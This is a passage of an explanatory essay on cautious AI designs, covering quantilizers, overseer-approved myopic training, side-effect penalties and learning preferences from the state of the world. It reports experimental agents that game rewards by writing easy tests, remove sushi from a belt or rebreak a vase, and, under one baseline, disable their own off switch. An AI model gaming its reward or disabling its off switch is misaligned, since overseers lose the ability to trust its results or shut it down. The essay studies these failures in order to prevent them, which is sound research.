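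A language model trained on human writing is one possible source of ordinary actions. But *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a system that stays close to what people would do is unlikely to take over the world and also unlikely to solve quantum chemistry, because people rarely do either. In a 2026 exchange with a reader of Forethought's newsletter, a defender of risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

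*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, predicts that optimising less would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It describes limiting how far ahead a system plans as more promising, and cites a 2025 study by Farquhar and colleagues of agents that write tests for a program and then write the program. An agent rewarded for the final result could learn to write easy tests. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by training each step on whether an overseer approved of it, with no reward for what happened later. Their method also addresses the disaster in five steps, provided the overseer can recognise a bad first step.

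### Penalising side effects

The recommender example showed how safe a system would be if it left every unmentioned good alone. Side-effect penalties try to achieve this without a list of those goods. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a reward of

*r* − *βd*

where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. An agent in a hurry should then walk around a vase instead of through it, because the shortcut gains so little. It can still break eggs to make an omelette if the omelette is worth enough.

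The choice of baseline matters a great deal, because using the starting state gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. The agent only had to cross the room, but it took the sushi off the belt, because the starting state could not be restored once the customer ate it. Holding every unmentioned good constant led to the same kind of problem with a growing tree.

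The baseline can instead be the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it broke. After collecting the reward, it put the vase back, because the vase was broken in the baseline world. Krakovna and colleagues solved both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment and by counting the action's later effects.

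They also needed a measure of distance that treats breaking a hundred vases as worse than breaking one. *Relative reachability* counts the future states that the agent has put out of reach:

*d* = average over all states *s* of max(*R*₀(*s*) − *R*(*s*), 0)

*R*(*s*) is how easily the agent can reach state *s* from the current state, and *R*₀(*s*) is how easily it could reach *s* from the baseline. Suppose a room holds three vases, each intact or broken, which makes eight possible states. Breaking one vase puts half of the states permanently out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking two raises it to 0.75, and breaking all three raises it to 0.875. The first broken vase therefore adds four times as much to the penalty as the third, though few owners would consider its loss four times as bad.

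*Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, replaces states with a set of other goals that the agent might have had:

*d* = average over the other goals of |*V*₀ − *V*|

*V* is the best score the agent could still get if it switched to one of these goals, and *V*₀ is the best it could have got from the baseline. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so it discourages the agent from gathering power that would help it with almost any goal.

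In Krakovna and colleagues' three main test worlds, agents using either measure with the moment-by-moment baseline avoided all the bad behaviour. A further test let the agent disable its off switch. When the baseline was doing nothing from the start, agents penalised only for lost abilities disabled the switch, while agents penalised for every change left it alone. But penalising every change also makes it harder for an agent to do good.

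These worlds were only a few squares across. The exact calculation compares every pair of possible states, so it is impractical in much larger worlds. In 2020, Turner and colleagues tried attainable utility preservation in bigger worlds based on the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple patterns grow and die. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue a single random goal was enough to prevent many side effects, and it only modestly reduced the agent's performance on the task.

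"Doing nothing" can be a poor baseline outside such worlds. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it stopped acting at any moment, the car would crash, so spilling coffee on the seats counts as harmless compared with the baseline.

### Preferences built into the world

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed another approach, in which a machine learns what people want by looking at the world, since people have already arranged much of it to suit themselves. If a vase stands unbroken in a busy room, the people who live there have probably been walking around it to keep it intact.

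A robot can learn that a woman cares about her vase without being told, by seeing that the vase is still intact after she has crossed the room many times. Suppose the robot starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she cares. If she doesn't, she has a 10% chance of breaking the vase each time she crosses the room. If she does, she never breaks it. When the vase is intact after one crossing, the chance that she cares rises only to 53%. When it is intact after 30, the chance rises to 96%, because a careless person's vase would survive that long only about 4% of the time.

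Shah and colleagues' method works roughly this way, but it needs a description of the world in terms of features such as whether the vase is intact. Krakovna and colleagues also expect the method to interfere with harmless changes, as the agent in the sushi restaurant did, because the method treats the starting state as the one people wanted.

A more basic difficulty is that the state of the world reflects what people could do as well as what they wanted. A tenant's flat may have been damp for ten years because her landlord refuses to repair it. A robot that overlooked this would infer that she likes the damp. Grace's example of a system that crushes every attempt to improve the world is an extreme version of the same mistake.

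### What caution costs

All these designs need someone to set the limits, which may take knowledge that nobody has. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of *β* for each penalty and kept the one that gave the best true performance, a score the agent never saw. Nobody has such a score for human welfare. Defenders can reply that rough limits are often enough. A heating target two degrees too high does little harm. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that if *α* were 10,000 times smaller than in their main example, the payment would be about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for a very capable system.

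Many AI systems can also stay within their own limits and still exceed a shared one. If 2,000 farms each have a system that takes up to a thousandth of a river, together they can empty it. Side-effect penalties may not help, because if the other farms are going to drain the river anyway, each system's share makes no difference compared with doing nothing and incurs no penalty. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) includes several agents in its safety tests partly for this kind of reason. Supporters of set points argue that systems with bounded needs can share more easily, but that is true only if their needs add up to less than the river holds. Somebody still has to set a limit for the whole group, as governments did for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

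Caution also means giving up benefits. A system that never strays far from what people already do probably won't cure cancer, and a company that uses one may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* argues that companies could reserve expensive, very safe systems for tasks that could end in catastrophe, which make up fewer than 1% of the total. If the safe system cost 20 times as much to run and handled 1% of the work, the total bill would rise by only 19%. This is a good approach for tasks that are obviously dangerous, such as designing viruses. It would have helped less with leaded petrol, because making engines run smoothly didn't look dangerous.

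An objective that protects the present state most benefits people who are already doing well. A system that penalised every departure from the status quo would be slow to free a prisoner from a labour camp. Krakovna and colleagues' penalty would still allow this if the reward were large enough. They also suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from people, but this would help the prisoner only if he were among the people they asked.
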